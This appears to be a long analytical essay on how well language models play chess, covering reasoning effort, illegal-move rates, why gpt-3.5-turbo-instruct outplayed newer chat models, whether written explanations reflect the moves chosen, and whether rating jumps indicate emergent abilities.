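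| Positions | Loss, minimal effort | Loss, moderate effort | Reduction | Tokens per move, moderate effort | Reduction per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 51 | 12 | 77% | 3,426 | 22.5% |
| Random-move | 493 | 72 | 85% | 11,800 | 7.2% |
| Scattered | 846 | 299 | 65% | 16,953 | 3.8% |

Pleiss and colleagues emphasise the last column and conclude that reasoning becomes less efficient as positions become less familiar. They suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised.

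The last column is weak evidence for this, because it is the percentage reduction divided by the number of tokens in thousands. The reduction can't exceed 100%, so a model that writes 16,953 tokens can't score above 5.9% per thousand even if it plays perfectly. GPT-5 wrote about five times as many tokens in scattered positions as in familiar ones, which accounts for most of the fall in its score.

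Familiar positions rank last instead of first when the gain is measured in centipawns. For every 1,000 tokens, GPT-5's loss fell by about 12 centipawns in familiar positions, 36 in random-move positions and 32 in scattered ones. This measure has the opposite bias, because there was little loss left to remove in familiar positions. Neither calculation shows what the last thousand tokens contributed. To find out, researchers would have to stop the model at several points and compare the moves it would play.

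The remaining loss of 299 centipawns in scattered positions comes partly from illegal moves. Pleiss and colleagues compare it to losing a knight or bishop on every move, but about 60 of the 500 answers were still illegal, and these account for roughly 120 of the 299. The legal moves lost only about 200 centipawns on average. At minimal reasoning effort, at least 350 of the answers were illegal, so reasoning made GPT-5 far better at finding legal moves on boards it can hardly have memorised.

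### Is low effort like blitz?

A model at low effort may be like a person playing blitz, and a model at high effort like the same person in a slow game. Models and people both usually blunder less when they think more. GPT-5 also wrote more in unfamiliar positions without being told to, much as people spend longer on moves they find difficult.

But strong human players get much less worse when they hurry. When Kasparov played several opponents at once, his results were only about 100 rating points below his usual ones. Gemini 3 Flash drops by about 1,500 points when its effort setting is lowered from medium to minimal, which puts it below a player that picks moves at random. The exact size of the drop depends on how the leaderboard rates very weak players, but grandmasters still play better than random in blitz.

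Reasoning effort also changes how the models rank against each other, whereas people who are good at slow chess are usually good at blitz. On the leaderboard, GPT-5.2 without reasoning is rated 645, well above Gemini 3 Flash at minimal effort, but when both use high effort, GPT-5.2 is nearly 700 points behind.

One reason may be that a model needs written reasoning for things a person can do at a glance. A blitz player can see the pieces and rarely has to check how a knight moves. A model may use part of its text to work out where the pieces are and which moves are legal, so reducing its effort is like giving a person less time and hiding part of the board. This would also explain why GPT-5 improved so much even in familiar openings. In the study by Kuperwajs and colleagues, extra time helped people only in the position where deep calculation changed the best move.

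A token limit works somewhat like a chess clock, although a person who is running out of time usually starts to play faster. Sereda arranged two games between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both at high effort and with $15 of tokens each. The models' longest answers reached about 25,000 tokens for one move. GPT-5.5 won the first game but used up its allowance during the second, then fell back to random moves and lost.

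### Checking a written line on the board

Written reasoning can look like calculation and still contain moves that don't work. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, trained a model called QUEEN to recommend a move, explain it and predict how the game will continue. They published part of one explanation, in which Black is to move and QUEEN expects this line:

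```
1... d1Q+  2. Kxd1 Kxe3  3. Kc2
```

Black turns a pawn into a queen with check, White's king captures the new queen, and Black's king captures a rook on e3. We can reconstruct much of the position, which the excerpt doesn't give. QUEEN also mentions Kxc5 as a possible first move for Black, so Black's king must be on d4, the only square next to both c5 and e3. QUEEN's third suggestion is Rxb7. It describes White as having two advanced pawns besides the rook, so those pawns must be on c5 and b7.

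The sacrifice makes sense if White's king starts on e2, where it protects the rook. Capturing the queen draws the king away, and Black can then take the rook. If the king had started on any other square next to d1, Black could have taken the rook at once and kept the pawn.

White's last move is harder to justify. The pawn on b7 is one step from becoming a queen, so White should promote it instead of moving the king, unless Black's rook controls b8. The excerpt doesn't show where that rook is, but if it can't reach b8, White gets a queen and Black's plan fails.

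Bhaskar and colleagues used Stockfish to check several models' predictions in 1,000 tactical positions, which shows more about how reliable such calculations are than a single line can. They counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected score by at least ten percentage points. The other models in the table ran at high effort.

| Model | First move sound | Whole line sound | Sound first moves followed by a mistake |
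|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 91.6% | 68.8% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.5% | 35.6% | 33% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave a completely sound line in about two-thirds of the positions, which would be hard without some ability to calculate. About a fifth of its good first moves came with a line that went wrong later. These later mistakes may not matter, since a player can choose a good move without foreseeing everything that follows. But in some cases, the model may have found the move another way and then added a line to support it.

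### Training a model to calculate in words

Developers have tried to improve written look-ahead by training models on chess. Dongyoon Hwang and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to try to develop strategic reasoning, and Bhaskar and colleagues count Hwang's work among several attempts that reached only modest strength. John Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied external planning, where a program runs the search and calls the model, and internal planning, where the model writes out the search itself.

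*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (April 2026) said that no language model had reached competition level by reasoning in words, and named o3 as the best reasoning model at chess. This was already out of date, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had beaten Maia-1900 the month before.

QUEEN is much stronger. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate its rating at 2697 on the Lichess scale, compared with 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model played 32 games. They first taught QUEEN to answer questions about the board and to imitate 15,000 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol. They then repeated the following process seven times:

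1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It explains the position that follows each of those moves.
3. Another language model combines these explanations into a new explanation of the original position.
4. Stockfish's evaluations filter out new explanations whose line is worse than the original one.
5. The model trains on the explanations that remain.

Each round therefore teaches the model to write immediately what it previously found by examining the next positions. QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over the seven rounds, with one setback.

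This shows that written look-ahead can improve a model's play, but not that a language model can reach a rating of 2697 by reasoning alone. QUEEN contains a Leela network, which processes the position and passes its internal activity to the language model. At the stage before the seven rounds, Bhaskar and colleagues tested replacing that network with a list of the pieces. The share of sound first moves in tactical positions fell from 73.9% to 9.7%, and the model lost all its games.

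QUEEN also plays worse than the Leela network inside it, so putting the network's knowledge into words loses some playing strength. But in 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time, so it doesn't simply copy Leela's choices.

### Do the written reasons cause the move?

More reasoning effort leads to better moves, so the written reasoning must affect the choice. This doesn't mean a model plays a move for the reasons it gives. The text might help by listing the pieces or giving the network more steps of calculation, while the stated reasons have little effect on the move.

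In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) tested whether models' explanations contain enough information to identify the moves they explain. She had models solve 200 endgame puzzles and explain their answers, then removed the move names from the explanations. If an explanation gives the real reasons for a move, another model should be able to work out the move from the position and the remaining text.

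Other models usually couldn't guess GPT-4.1-mini's move from its edited explanation. On 50 of the puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B guessed the move 7.3% of the time with the edited explanation, compared with 4.7% from the position alone. With the full explanation, it succeeded 68% of the time, mostly because the text named the move. GPT-4.1-mini recovered its own move from its edited explanations in almost 40% of cases, but it may simply have chosen the same move again.

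The low success rates are partly due to Llama, which often failed to name any move. A strong player might have succeeded more often with the same explanations. Still, the explanations could sound expert without leading to the right answer. In pawn endings, GPT-4.1-mini found the solution 14.0% of the time when its explanation mentioned an idea typical of such endings and 11.1% when it didn't.

Irrelevant text can influence a model's choice of move. Parfenova had Qwen2.5-32B rank all the legal moves in 50 positions. Given only the position, the model put the correct move in its top three about 40% of the time. Adding an explanation from a different puzzle lowered that rate by 16 to 18 percentage points for two of the three explanation styles. A person given advice about the wrong board would probably notice and ignore it.

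Most of these models are old or small, and an explanation given with an answer differs from the long reasoning that models such as GPT-5 write beforehand. A stronger test would be to edit that reasoning before the model chooses its move, either by inserting a false refutation of the best move or by deleting the line that shows why a tempting move fails. If the model then changed its choice, the written line would be part of the cause; otherwise, the model must have had another basis for its move.

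## Why did one model of 2023 outplay its successors?

Most of today's strong models need written reasoning to play well, but gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the completion model that Carlini connected to Lichess, did not. OpenAI released it in September 2023, and more than a year later it still played much better chess than most newer models, including OpenAI's own. The gap could be due to differences in the models' training text, in how their developers tuned them afterwards or in how people asked them for moves.

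### The first reports

Grant Slatton (2023) announced the model's ability on Twitter. Days earlier, Slatton had tried to build a chess bot from GPT-4, expecting a rating of about 1000. The prompts included long instructions, descriptions of the board and requests to reason step by step, but GPT-4 lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. Slatton then gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct a plain move record formatted like a grandmaster's game. It beat a level of Stockfish that Slatton put at 1700 and lost respectably to one at 2000, which suggested a rating of about 1800.

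Slatton also noticed that when the model made a bad move against Stockfish's stronger levels, it could still predict the reply that punished it. A distracted player likewise sees the threat only after moving. The observation is informal, and some of the replies may have been obvious captures, but it suggests that even a little search could have prevented some of the model's blunders.

In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) ran a larger test on a budget of $100. He had four OpenAI models play 878 games, most against Stockfish at levels rated between about 1300 and 2000. The table shows the games against Stockfish. The models' ratings leave out games with an illegal move.

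| Model | Type | Games | Games with an illegal move | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Completion | 439 | 16% | 1743 |
| GPT-4 | Chat | 94 | 32% | 1371 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat | 30 | 93% | not estimated |
| text-davinci-003 | Completion | 52 | 98% | not estimated |

If games with an illegal move count as losses, the first two ratings fall to 1696 and 1305, so illegal moves explain little of the gap between the two models. Acher estimated gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's overall rating at 1750, give or take 50 points. He also changed the header of the game record, replacing the world championship with an ordinary tournament and lowering the players' ratings by more than a hundred points. The model played about as well as before, which supports Carlini's suspicion that the famous names made little difference.

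### Did it really break the rules in 16% of its games?

Acher's figure is roughly consistent with a tally, apparently Karvonen's, that someone posted in reply to Slatton. The tally covered 180 games and found that 99.7% of the model's 8,000 moves were legal. The other 0.3% is 24 moves, enough to affect up to 13% of the games. Acher's 16% is also a share of games. His 70 illegal answers came from 23,066 moves, so his rate per move was 0.3% too.

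Most of these answers were not mistakes about the board. Acher published the text of every illegal answer, so we can sort them.

| Answer from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Number |
|---|---|
| The result "1-0", or the start of it | 53 |
| A pawn promotion that didn't name the new piece | 6 |
| The start of a written comment | 5 |
| A move that was impossible on the board | 6 |

"1-0" means that White has won. The model gave all but one of these answers when it was playing Black, and Acher's header had already recorded a win for White. He checked 48 of the positions with Stockfish and found that White had a forced checkmate in 19 and a large advantage in another 25. A human would often have resigned there, and the game record would have ended with "1-0", so the model had predicted the text well even though it hadn't given the program the move it needed.

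Only six of 23,066 answers, or about one in 3,800, were moves that were illegal in the position. GPT-4 made such a move about once in 160, even though Acher's program helped it by completing its pawn promotions, which the program did not do for the other model.

Strange positions did not make gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct much more likely to break the rules. Acher began 73 games with ten random moves, and the model then made an illegal move in only two of them. He didn't estimate a rating from these games because the random moves usually left one side with a clear advantage. Strange positions may have affected the quality of the model's moves more than their legality. One player rated in the 1900s lost more games than they won against the model in normal play, but found it no stronger than a chat model after an unusual opening that kept the position closed.

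### The comparison with newer models

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight had 13 language models play Stockfish at its lowest setting, and only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that every model got the same instructions, which told it that it was a chess grandmaster and should choose its next move in standard notation.

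According to Dynomight's post, as quoted by a Hackaday reader, the program let the open models, which anyone can download and run, choose only from legal moves. It gave OpenAI's models up to ten attempts at a legal move and picked one at random if they all failed. No model could lose by forfeit, so the weak ones must have lost because their moves were bad, although the program may have picked some of the bad moves for OpenAI's models at random.

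*Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, a forum post about the experiment, lists four explanations that Dynomight proposed:

- Large models learn chess from their training text, but tuning them to follow instructions destroys the ability.
- OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games than other models.
- Some designs of transformer learn chess better than others.
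- Different kinds of training text compete, so a model learns chess only if enough of its text is chess.

Some readers preferred a simpler explanation, which was that OpenAI had cheated.

### Was there a hidden engine?

In crescit_eundo's Hacker News thread *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, swiftcoder suggested that OpenAI had added special treatment for chess to this one model and dropped it when the publicity faded. scott_w suspected that the model recognised a chess game and passed the moves to an engine.

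The model's errors make it very unlikely that it was using a chess engine. An engine does not output an incomplete pawn promotion, or stop giving moves to start a comment that apparently cites a game by grandmaster Peter Leko. There is also no reason for an engine to bring out its king in reply to a joke opening, or to solve fewer puzzles when an implausible series of moves led to the position, as this model did in Carlini's tests.

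Acher's tests at different temperatures are further evidence that the model chose its own moves instead of copying them from a chess engine. Its rating was 1789 at a temperature of zero and 1573 at 0.8. A higher temperature makes a language model choose less probable moves more often, and more of those are mistakes. If the model had only been copying an engine's moves, the higher temperature should have lowered its rating much less.

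The possibility that OpenAI deliberately trained the model on chess is harder to rule out. People in Slatton's thread pointed out that somebody had added a chess test to OpenAI's public collection of model tests six months earlier. This shows that somebody wanted to measure chess ability, but not that OpenAI trained a model to improve it. If OpenAI did, that would be a version of the second explanation on Dynomight's list.

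### Chess games in the training data

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper about whether weak models can supervise stronger ones, reports that GPT-4's training text included move records of games between players rated 1800 or higher. This is the best evidence about OpenAI's training data. The paper doesn't cover gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but OpenAI probably wouldn't have collected such games for one model and left them out of the other.

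A few million games are enough to teach a network to play. Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, reports that an early version of his chess-only transformer reached a rating of about 1300 after one day of training on four consumer graphics cards. One version reached 1500 after a few more days. He concluded that the OpenAI model's performance was "not magic", since a network many times smaller had come within 300 points of it.

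The same kind of evidence counts against the idea that only some designs can learn chess. Dynomight's test included a small model from Llama, Meta's family of open models. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a Llama model trained on chess data won or drew more than half of its games against a level of Stockfish rated about 2500. The study estimates the model's rating at 2630 and uses Acher's figure of 1750 for the OpenAI model.

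There is less evidence on whether training on other text makes a model worse at chess. Karvonen mentions that he trained GPT-2 further on an even mix of web text and chess games, and that it learned to play while still writing plausible prose. But chess makes up only a tiny share of a general model's training text, and at that share the other text could still hinder it from learning to play.

Training data explains why OpenAI's model beat models from other companies, which may have collected few chess games or none. Willison wrote in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (November 2024) that no other company's model had yet shown any talent for chess. But training data can't explain why the model also beat GPT-4, whose training text is known to have included games by good players.

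### Did conversational tuning destroy the ability?

GPT-4 seems to have been good at chess before OpenAI tuned it for conversation. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested untuned models from the GPT-4 family on 5,000 Lichess puzzles. The models were given the full list of moves leading to each position, in the same format as in their training text, and had to produce the first move of the solution. They did well enough without any training on puzzles that the paper calls their results a strong baseline, and larger models did better. Boris Power, who worked at OpenAI, had also mentioned an unpublished rating of about 1800. Slatton understood this as GPT-4's rating and came to believe it after seeing gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct play.

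Acher called his results the first solid evidence that training for chat makes a model worse at a well-defined problem. However, he also prompted his two main models differently. He gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct a game record to continue, but gave GPT-4 an instruction to play like a grandmaster, followed by the moves as separate messages. The gap in their play could have come from the tuning, the prompts or both.

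The simplest tuning explanation, that instruction tuning always destroys chess ability, is also wrong. OpenAI had tuned gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to follow instructions too, and it still played well. Completion models are not always good at chess either. Acher's other completion model, text-davinci-003, made an illegal move in every game but one.

Dynomight found that within other companies' model families, the untuned and chat models played at much more similar levels. This fits the training-data explanation, since tuning can't take away an ability a model never had. But one reader of *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight* objected that the untuned models were given a prompt written as instructions, although they work best when continuing a text. The test may therefore have underestimated their ability.

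A direct test would give GPT-4 the same game records before and after its conversational tuning, but outside researchers couldn't run it. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 out of their comparison in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* because OpenAI offered it only as a chat service, which their method couldn't use.

### How the moves reach the model

Experiments that change only the prompt given to a single chat model can separate the effect of format from that of tuning.

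An early example is *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, which used a "magic prompt" that the author's friend had found online. The prompt told ChatGPT that it was a grandmaster playing Black and asked for a move without commentary. The author then sent the full list of moves so far on every turn. With this prompt, the older GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT usually made legal moves for 20 or 30 turns and played at an estimated level of about 1000. In an ordinary conversation, it failed to find a legal move by move 8 in one game and move 14 in another.

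Even with the magic prompt, ChatGPT tried to capture its own queen on move 33 of one game and to move a rook through its own pawn on move 20 of another, so the author's conclusion that it had fully learned the rules goes too far. Still, it played much better with that prompt than in ordinary conversation, so it was more capable than its failures there suggested. We can't tell from so few games which part of the prompt helped.

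Another group of researchers tested the parts separately on gpt-3.5-turbo, a chat model. They picked a random point in each of several thousand games and asked for the next move. Some prompts put the whole game so far in a single message. Others put each move in its own message, with one player's moves assigned to the user and the other's to the model. The model chose worse moves, and more illegal ones, when the moves came in separate messages. Among the prompts that nearly always produced something readable as a move, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25%.

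The researchers then fine-tuned the model on good moves, once for each format. If the format were only a superficial obstacle, this training should have removed it. It largely removed the differences between the single-message prompts, and the models trained on those prompts often chose the same moves. But the models trained on alternating messages were still clearly worse at making legal moves. More training might have closed the gap, since the model had probably seen far more chess in the ordinary format before fine-tuning.

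None of the fine-tuned models made legal moves as reliably as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which failed on about 0.1% of moves as White and 0.25% as Black. But with the best prompts, the chat model's legal moves were of about the same quality even before fine-tuning. This comparison used only positions where every version found a legal move, so it left out many of the harder ones.

People also find some formats harder than others, as the blindfold games show, but a blindfold master can build up the position from moves received one at a time, as Marc Lang did in his record exhibition. The chat model played worse because the moves were in separate messages, even though the conversation still contained all of them. Its skill seems to depend on a particular arrangement of text in a way that a master's doesn't.

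### An ability that doesn't show

In a second post, Dynomight tried to get better chess out of GPT-4o, a chat model OpenAI released in 2024. Willison reports that two changes to the prompt helped most. Dynomight added three examples, each showing an input and a legal move as the answer, and had the model repeat all the moves so far before adding its own. With prompts like these, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

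Three examples can't teach a model chess, because they give the answer for only three inputs and the model has to deal with thousands of positions it has never seen. They can show the model what kind of text should come next, so most of the skill that appeared must have been in the network already. Two models may therefore play at different levels without differing in what they can do. Someone who compared the two models only with Dynomight's original prompt would have concluded that GPT-4o had never learned to play.

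The gain from repeating the moves is harder to interpret. Repetition puts an unbroken game record directly before the answer, the arrangement that the fine-tuning experiment favoured, so it may have only revealed an ability the model already had. But the extra text also gives the network more steps of calculation, which could have improved its play beyond that existing ability. Having the model write equally long but unrelated text before its move would help to separate these explanations.

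When researchers testing gpt-3.5-turbo added a line of example moves to the prompt, the model made many more illegal moves. The line contained isolated moves with no games, and one move was in incorrect notation. Nobody could have predicted the size of these effects by reading the prompts, which is a reason to try several formats before concluding that a model can't play.

Good play is stronger evidence about a model's chess ability than bad play. A model that plays dozens of sound games in one format must have the ability. If it plays badly in one format, it may lack the ability, or the prompt may have failed to bring it out. Failures in more formats strengthen the case that the model can't play, but they can't prove it. Acher's low rating for GPT-4 should be treated with the same caution because, although he worked considerably on the prompt, he used essentially one format.

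The most likely explanation combines training data and format. OpenAI's models learned chess from a large collection of good games, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct received its moves in the same format as those games. GPT-4 and GPT-4o probably learned from similar games, but the chat format kept them from using much of what they had learned. Tuning may also have done some lasting damage, since GPT-4o did not quite match gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct even with the improved prompts.

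### Have newer models caught up?

The best reasoning models have overtaken gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, is rated 600 points above it on the Lichess-based leaderboard. Many other recent models haven't caught up. GPT-5.2 is more than 500 points behind it even at high reasoning effort, and recent models that answer with little or no written reasoning are usually at least 1,000 points behind.

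*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) shows a similar gap between GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, and the chat version, gpt-5-chat. The puzzles were sorted by tactical theme, such as forks and discovered attacks. GPT-5 solved between 68% and 100% of the puzzles in each theme for which figures are available, while gpt-5-chat solved between 28% and 68%.

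The successors have therefore caught up, but they play differently: the 2023 model continued a game record, while the current leaders write at length before each move. The writing may help them calculate, but it also lets them restate the position in a form they can use more easily, much as Dynomight had GPT-4o repeat the moves. We can't tell from their ratings how well they would play if they only continued a game record. By November 2024, according to Willison, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was the last completion model OpenAI still offered.

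## Does a jump in strength mean a new kind of cognition?

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, is rated 148 on the Lichess-based leaderboard, below the random mover. Its successor o3 came out four months later and is rated 1334. By the rating formula, o3 should score 99.9% against o1. Even a gap that wide does not necessarily mean that o3 thinks about chess in a new way.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the ratings alone, because a slightly more reliable player can get far better results over whole games.

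### How a small gain can look like a jump

As before, suppose a model makes 40 moves per game, each legal with probability m. If the first illegal move loses, it finishes a share m^40 of its games. If the test forgives one illegal move, as the Lichess-based leaderboard does, we add the chance of making exactly one:

m^40 + 40(1 − m)m^39

| Legal moves | Games finished, none forgiven | Games finished, one forgiven |
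|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 8% |
| 95% | 13% | 40% |
| 97% | 30% | 66% |
| 99% | 67% | 94% |
| 99.5% | 82% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 99.9% |

A rise from 97% to 99% is hard to notice move by move, but under the strict rule it more than doubles the number of finished games. The jump also comes at a different point under each rule. The same improvement, from 97% to 99.5%, raises the share of finished games by 52 percentage points under the strict rule and 32 under the lenient one. These figures are only a guide, because real illegal moves are more common late in the game.

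On the leaderboard, 92.9% of o1's first attempts were legal, and 99.2% of o3's. By the lenient formula, o1 would finish about 21% of 40-move games and o3 about 96%. o1 still won 55 of its 83 games, probably because its opponents were so weak that many forfeited first. The published results don't show how it lost the other 28, but if those were all forfeits, o1 could have played as well as o3 in the games it finished and still ended up with a rating near 148.

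Legal blunders add up in the same way. A player who avoids a losing blunder on 97% of moves gets through 40 moves without one in 30% of games. At 99%, that rises to 67% of games. Against an opponent who punishes every blunder, the more accurate player would seem to be in a different class.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have debated the same question about other tasks. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones don't, and nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' trend. A survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

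In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. For example, a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit of a four-digit answer right half the time gets 6% of the answers right, while one that gets each digit right 90% of the time gets 66%. The calculation is the same as the one for finished games, with four digits in place of 40 moves. When Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much of each answer was wrong, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size.

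Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can measure the wrong thing. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. Scoring chess moves by their text has the same problem, since "Qa5" and "Qa4" differ by one character but one may lose the queen when the other doesn't. Centipawn loss is a better form of partial credit because it measures how much harm a move does.

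Other researchers found jumps that remain under smoother measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tracked the probability that models gave to the correct answer on multiple-choice tests over the course of training. The probability stayed flat until the models' general error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and then it rose. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time, including the length of the words a small model produced. Schaeffer and colleagues had already acknowledged that some jumps might be real.

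Two later studies in the survey are more relevant to chess. Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained at least 200 small transformers at each size, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. Near the size at which the ability appeared, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. The chance of success rose gradually with size. Companies usually release one model at a time, so an apparent jump between two releases may partly reflect whether each model's training run happened to succeed.

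Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large amount of web text. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, the model learned almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, it learned far more. If the same is true of chess games, a company could produce a sudden jump in chess strength by modestly increasing the share of games in the training text. The model would play better because it had more examples to learn from.

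By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed the scores of more than 5,700 open models on twelve tests and found no sharp transition in any of the tests. However, averaging over so many different models could hide a jump within one family.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think the shape of the curve can't show whether an ability is emergent. They would call it emergent only if researchers could find a compact mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour without referring to every weight. Karvonen's work on chess-only transformers comes close to this. He found a readable representation of the board inside the network, and changed the network's moves by editing it. But his network had only 50 million parameters, so tracking the board doesn't require a large or recent model.

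### What would count as a real change

If curves can't show whether a new model thinks differently, we need to look at how it plays. Four signs would be informative.

A player with a new method should make new types of errors, not just fewer of the same ones. A change in the mix of errors doesn't show that the method is new. When Toshniwal and colleagues trained a network of the same design on more games, confusion about which piece was moving almost vanished, and failing to deal with check became the most common error.

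The rules of chess don't depend on how familiar a position is, so a model that applies them should keep making legal moves even when the pieces stand on random squares.

Extra thinking time does little for a player who relies on recognition, which is quick, but it should do more for one who calculates, especially in positions where the obvious move fails. Strength that grows with thinking time therefore suggests calculation. However, the player could also use the extra time to read the board, which is useful but isn't look-ahead.

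A player who works from the rules should judge a position and its rotated or colour-swapped copy the same way. Training on rotated boards could also produce this agreement, so it would be convincing evidence that a model works from the rules only if the model had no such training.

The table applies these signs to three steps in the history of language models.

| Sign | GPT-2 to the models of 2023 | Chat models to reasoning models | 2025 to late 2026 |
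|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of a new type | No clear evidence | Partly | No published comparison |
| Legal play in strange positions | After random openings, but not on scattered boards | Much better, except in check | Tested only with little or no reasoning |
| Strength grows with thinking time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same answer for equivalent positions | No | Not in the one reasoning model tested | Not tested |

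### From GPT-2 to the models of 2023

Noever and colleagues' GPT-2 made illegal moves about a tenth of the time, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct almost never did. The amount of chess in the training data probably explains much of this improvement.

Models from between the two support this. *Galactica* (2022) describes a family of scientific language models whose training text included 19,426 chess games, each with a diagram of the board after every move. The models were tested on finding checkmate in one move. The smallest, with 125 million parameters, succeeded 0.54% of the time, and the largest, almost a thousand times larger at 120 billion, succeeded only 3.03% of the time. Karvonen's much smaller network, trained on 16 million games, played at a rating of about 1300.

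The 2023 models also failed in some of the ways earlier models had. GPT-4 left pieces where Harth could take them, as GPT-2 had left its queen for Alexander. Carlini's model solved about half as many puzzles when an absurd series of moves led to the same board, so its answers depended partly on how the game had reached the position. Slatton asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, and it still lost badly to an engine that looked one move ahead.

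gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did keep to the rules in most games that began with random moves. Boards reached that way keep many ordinary features, though, and the chat model GPT-3.5 made illegal moves in more than 95% of the scattered positions. These results fit a model that had learned from many more good games and was better at adapting them.

### From chat models to reasoning models

Pleiss and colleagues measured how much average centipawn loss fell from one GPT generation to the next, with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning effort. The gains shrank as positions became less familiar. The researchers concluded that newer models improve mainly where training data is rich.

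GPT-5 at moderate effort gives a very different result. The last row of the table combines their figures for the new generation and for the effect of reasoning. In scattered positions, for example, 94.3% of GPT-4o's loss remained in GPT-5 at minimal effort, and 35.3% of that remained after reasoning. Multiplying the two gives 33.3% of GPT-4o's loss, a reduction of 67%.

| Step | Familiar | Random-move | Scattered |
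|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 71% | 35% | 9% |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5, minimal effort | 70% | 11% | 6% |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5, moderate effort | 93% | 87% | 67% |

As Pleiss and colleagues report, models that answered with little reasoning had almost stopped improving in unfamiliar positions. Progress resumed when models wrote out their reasoning, and the strongest models at chess no longer depend on answering with little reasoning.

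The slowdown in the first two rows may also come partly from counting every illegal move as the same large loss. In scattered positions, GPT-4o gave legal moves almost eight times as often as GPT-3.5 when both wrote moves as starting and ending squares, while GPT-5 at minimal effort barely improved on GPT-4o. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o therefore greatly increased the share of legal moves but only slightly reduced the measured loss, and the step to GPT-5 changed both only slightly.

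Reasoning also changed which rules the model broke. At moderate effort, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in the 500 random-move positions. In the scattered positions, its illegal-move rate was 0.9% (about two moves in 230) when it was not in check and 21.9% when it was. GPT-3.5's rates in the same two cases were 87.8% and 99.3%.

This is good evidence of a change in how the model plays. GPT-5 had hardly any suitable examples to imitate on those boards, yet it nearly always found a legal move when it was not in check. It still has a specific weakness with check, which small chess-only networks share. The models may have a new procedure for applying most of the rules but carry out one part of it badly.

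A blogger tested four OpenAI models in a tournament that included chess and an invented variant of about the same complexity, which the models could not have seen in training. The models, a player that moved at random and a human side made up of the blogger's friends and family all played each other once at each game. A player forfeited only after more than 20 illegal attempts in a row, so forfeits should have mattered much less than in most tests. The table gives points out of five, with half a point for a draw.

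| Player | Chess | Invented variant |
|---|---|---|
| Random mover | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.5 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 4 |
| People | 5 | 4.5 |

GPT-5, the only reasoning model, was well ahead of the other models at both games. The blogger expected the models to do worse at the invented games, where they couldn't use remembered strategy, and was surprised that they didn't. If GPT-5's advantage came only from remembering more chess, it should have shrunk in the variant.

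Five games are far too few to establish this. A player who wins 60% of games in the long run has about a one-in-three chance of winning at least four out of five. GPT-5 could therefore be much weaker at the variant than at chess without it showing in the scores.

The people were mostly beginners, all rated below 1000 by the blogger's estimate, but they still beat every model at chess. In one game GPT-4.1 lost its queen to a lone king. GPT-5 spent hours trying to force checkmate with a queen and a knight, failed, and eventually won by promoting a pawn to a second queen. It kept to a plan, which the random mover can't do, but a competent player would have needed only the queen and king to force checkmate.

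The blogger saw the results as progress in "shallow thinking" without much progress in "deep thinking", because GPT-5 beat the people at simpler games such as Connect 4 but lost to them at chess. Another explanation is that winning a chess game takes more good decisions in a row, so the same reliability on each move would produce worse results, as it does in the calculation of finished games.

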